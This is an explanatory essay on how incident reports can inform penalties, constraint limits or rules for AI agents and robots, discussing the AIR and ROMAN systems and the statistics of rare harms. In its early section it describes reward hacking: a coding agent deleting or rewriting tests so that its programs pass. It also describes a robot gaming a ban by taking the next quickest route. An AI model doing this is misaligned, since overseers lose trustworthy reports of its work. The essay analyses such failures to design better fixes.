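Choosing between a penalty and a rule takes information that outsiders rarely have. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need the system's activity logs, its documentation and details of the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack this material, including any reasoning the AI agent wrote down before it acted. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in how developers built the system, the situation it was used in and the system's own errors, such as misreading a request. They also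 point out that one fault can have more than one remedy. A developer might respond to a misspecified reward by redesigning it or by stating the task's goals more clearly.

The same sentence in an incident report could lead to a heavier penalty or a change in the scoring, depending on why the developer thinks the agent misbehaved. Suppose a coding agent earns a point for every test its program passes, and it deletes a test that it keeps failing. If the developer thinks that deleting tests is an isolated bad habit, a heavier penalty for deletion seems right. But if the agent would do anything that raises the number of passes, it might respond to that penalty by rewriting the test so that every program passes. The better fix is then to change the scoring, for example by running a separate set of tests that the agent can't touch.

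### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the investigation shows that the shortcut itself was the problem. Crossing the car park saves two minutes, worth 2 points, and injures someone once in 1,000 uses. If the reward subtracts a penalty P for each injury, the average penalty per crossing is P/1,000. The robot gives up the shortcut only if that is greater than 2, so P has to be above 2,000.

A designer might prefer to penalise each use of the car park, since the planner can detect a car park but can't predict that a boy will be behind a van. The right penalty is the harm of an injury multiplied by the chance of one per use. If the company values a broken wrist at 5,000 points and one happens every 1,000 uses, the penalty should be 5 points per use, which is enough to deter a shortcut worth 2 points.

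| Estimated frequency of injury | Penalty per injury needed to stop the shortcut | Penalty per use, if an injury counts as 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.5 |

A tenfold error in the frequency makes either kind of penalty wrong by a factor of ten, but in opposite directions. Suppose the true frequency is 1 in 1,000, but staff report only one injury in ten, so the company uses the bottom row. The robot will then make a detour of up to 20 minutes, instead of the intended two or so, if the penalty is 20,000 per injury, but will keep driving through the car park if the penalty is half a point per use.

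Errors of this size are hard to avoid. If the company's records show one injury in 1,000 uses, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. The penalty needed to stop the shortcut could therefore be from about 360 to 79,000. Software that extracts the events can add more error. Jev gave probabilities to two decimal places, so for an event that occurs in one description in 1,000, the nearest values it could give were 0 and 0.01, and 0.01 is ten times too high. Rafe and Das also found that Jev's probabilities overstated how common events were. Adjusting them to fit human labels cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

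A system that learns by trial and error may never encounter a rare penalty, however large. In 1,000 practice runs through the car park, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody gets hurt. If nobody does, the system would learn that the shortcut carries no penalty.

### Setting a limit instead

The company can also choose the highest injury rate it will accept and let the training process find the penalty. Training maximises the ordinary reward minus λ for each injury, and after each round it updates λ:

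new λ = max(0, old λ + η · (measured injury rate − limit)).

η sets the step size. The penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises when injuries exceed the limit and falls when they are below it, though never below zero.

Suppose the limit is one injury in 10,000 trips, η is 1,000,000 and λ starts at 0. The robot takes the shortcut on every trip, so the injury rate is 1 in 1,000 and λ rises by 900 a round. After three rounds λ reaches 2,700, and the robot goes round by the road. Injuries stop and λ falls by 100 a round until it drops below 2,000 and the robot returns to the car park. λ keeps rising and falling across this threshold of 2,000, which nobody has to calculate in advance. In the long run, the robot takes the shortcut in about one round in ten, which produces the injury rate that the limit permits.

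Someone still has to choose the limit, but parents and insurers can sensibly debate a limit of one injury per 10,000 trips much more easily than a penalty of 2,000 points. Each type of harm also needs its own limit, because a formula that only counts injuries gives a bruise the same weight as a broken wrist.

The method still depends on the measured rate. If only one injury in ten enters the count, the rate appears to be exactly at the limit, so λ never changes. The company would also need about 30,000 trips without an injury to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000. Training therefore has to happen mostly in simulation, which records every injury but includes boys on scooters only if somebody thought to add them.

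### A rule written after the incident

The company can forbid the school car park without knowing how often injuries happen there. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that writes rules of this kind for AI agents, language models that act through tools such as a web browser.

A developer first writes plain-English instructions for each kind of incident. Each instruction specifies the tool to watch, the condition that counts as an incident and the remedy. For example, one applies when the agent runs Python code. The condition is that a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder, and the remedy is to delete the copy and make sure no other sensitive files are exposed.

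Suppose a user asks the agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration, and the agent copies a sensitive system file into a temporary folder. AIR then works through four steps:

1. After the command has run, the agent examines the folder and decides that the condition is met.
2. It deletes the copy, checks for others and abandons the task.
3. It writes a new rule, using its plan, the command, the state of the folder and the condition. The new rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into user folders.
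4. On later tasks, the agent compares each plan with the rule before acting, and AIR blocks the plan if it matches.

No person approves the new rule or writes the incident report. The agent works from its own record of what it did, which avoids vague and missing reports, but AIR detects only the kinds of incident for which a developer has written a condition.

To test whether the rules prevented repeat incidents, Xiao and colleagues drew random samples of tasks designed to lead to harm and ran them three times. The agents, all based on GPT-5, had no rules in the first round. In the second round, they had the rules written after the first and could add to or refine them after any new incident.

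| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 (no rules) | Incidents, round 2 | Incidents, round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Does household tasks in a simulation | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Xiao and colleagues give no figures for agents that repeated the tasks without rules. An agent may refuse a request one day and accept it the next, so chance could explain some of the drop from 54 incidents to 6, but the drop is much too large to be chance alone. A more serious limitation is that the later rounds used the same tasks that had produced the rules. Still, nine rules were enough for 54 incidents, so many of the rules must have covered several tasks, which suggests that they would also prevent some incidents in new tasks.

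A rule that blocked everything would also have reduced the incidents to zero, so Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on 50 safe household tasks that closely resembled dangerous ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork. AIR flagged none of them as incidents, though with only 50 tasks the true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent. It also raised no false alarms on 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only eight of those. Both tests counted safe tasks wrongly flagged as incidents, but the paper doesn't separately count harmless plans that the new rules blocked. The checks also made safe tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer.

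### What a rule can and can't do

A rule takes effect on the next task without retraining, and an engineer can read or delete it. It also doesn't change unrelated behaviour, whereas adjusting penalties can. In the simulated car, for example, a remark about dizziness changed the balance between braking and collision risk. A rule also holds however much time breaking it would save, while a large enough time saving can outweigh a penalty.

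The results depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the developer's instructions, using three examples and some sample tasks. These instructions detected between 85 and 96 per cent of incidents, depending on the agent. Some were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other dangerous objects. Others were so broad that they would cause false alarms, and a few required something impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check the instructions.

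Rules work less well for harms that are a matter of judgment. Even with instructions written by people, AIR flagged only 22 of 30 incidents in which the agent wrote biased code. Xiao and colleagues say that in such categories the agent often failed to produce the intended fault, but they count all 30 as incidents in their own figures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. An automatic system like AIR would not write a rule for an incident it didn't detect.

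A plan can also be worded too vaguely to match any rule, and harm can build up over many steps that are each acceptable. More fundamentally, a rule does not change the reward. The delivery robot still gains a point for every minute it saves, so if the company bans it from the car park, it will take the next quickest route, which may be across the playground. The rule also keeps the robot out at eleven at night, when the car park is empty.

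### Weights from the traffic penalty code

Governments have already published something like a list of penalty weights for traffic offences. In China, for example, running a red light carries a six-point penalty. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such documents to derive weights for testing self-driving software. The weights affect which traffic situations the test program generates to make the car break the law, not how the car drives.

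A language model reads the official penalty regulations and the national driver-training manual. It gives each offence a score from 0 to 4 for severity and another for how often it occurs, and then

weight = severity × occurrence / 4.

An offence that is often fatal but rare, with scores of 4 and 1, gets a weight of 1, as does a moderately serious and fairly common one with scores of 2 and 2. This follows the same logic as multiplying harm by frequency, but on a compressed scale. A 4 for occurrence counts only four times as much as a 1, whereas one offence may be a thousand times as common as another. The occurrence score is also the model's estimate from the documents, not a count. These weights may be good enough for deciding what to test first, but for a planner that has to trade injuries against minutes, the difference between a penalty of 200 and one of 20,000 matters.

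A senior traffic police officer, two developers of driving software and two test engineers reviewed the weights. Chi and colleagues don't report how many weights the review changed. They also repeated the scoring with models from four families (GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen), and the rankings of offences correlated at between 0.91 and 0.95. The weights therefore depend little on the choice of model, although all four could share the same mistake.

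In each simulated drive, a program measures how badly the car broke each law and multiplies the result by the law's weight. The largest product becomes the reward for the test generator, which learns to produce high-scoring situations more often. Chi and colleagues used this generator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and compared it with two earlier ones. The table shows the average number of violations per situation.

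| Type of junction | ROMAN | ABLE | LawBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | 9.86 | 9.12 | 4.90 |
| One-way roads | 8.07 | 7.23 | 3.44 |
| Two-way roads | 6.41 | 5.94 | 4.11 |
| One-way road and two-way road | 7.15 | 7.07 | 6.78 |

The improvements that the paper highlights, 8 per cent over ABLE and 56 per cent over LawBreaker, are for two-way roads. At the last type of junction, the improvements were only 1 and 5 per cent. ROMAN was the only generator to trigger violations of all 81 legal clauses in the test, including the one against driving into a congested junction.

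These results are weak evidence for the weights, because the averages count a minor offence and a deadly one equally. A more relevant comparison is with an unweighted version of ROMAN, which covered fewer of the clauses that the weights had marked as important. This shows that the weights direct the search as intended, but not that they mark the right clauses as important.

### The missing link from reports to weights

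No published system appears to learn a machine's penalty weights from incident reports from start to finish. Uddin, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2026) built something close for road engineering. Their system, described in *Crash Narrative-Guided Countermeasure Recommendation Using Large Language Models*, recommends safety measures for junctions from police descriptions of crashes. They tested it on 312 fatal and serious crashes at 115 junctions in Florida. It suggested an average of 3.9 measures per junction, of which 3.1 matched the researchers' list. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to help read the crash reports when they prepared that list, so the test measures agreement with their judgment, not how many crashes the measures would prevent.

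Uddin and colleagues could draw on a public catalogue of how well road-safety measures work. At one junction, drivers turning left on a flashing yellow arrow had repeatedly pulled out in front of oncoming traffic. The catalogue gives a factor of 0.239 for letting drivers turn left only on a green arrow, which means left-turn crashes should fall to about 24 per cent of their previous number. There seems to be no comparable catalogue for changes to an AI system's reward.

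The reports also lack much of what a learner would need. Sidhu and colleagues found no agreement on whether a failure that happens again is a new incident, or on how to count harm from one model used in many places, so nobody can calculate how often incidents occur. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, but the EU's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has occurred. Other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted system for doing this in AI. Leaving out near misses would be a real loss for the delivery company, because those in the car park are probably much more common than injuries and would reveal the danger sooner.

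There is also no consensus on whether a report should contain enough detail to establish the cause or should only identify incidents that deserve an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues propose that people first report what they can reasonably know, then add technical details and causes in linked follow-up reports. They also want each entry marked as known, estimated or unknown. A learner could then give less weight to an estimated number of injuries than to a known one.
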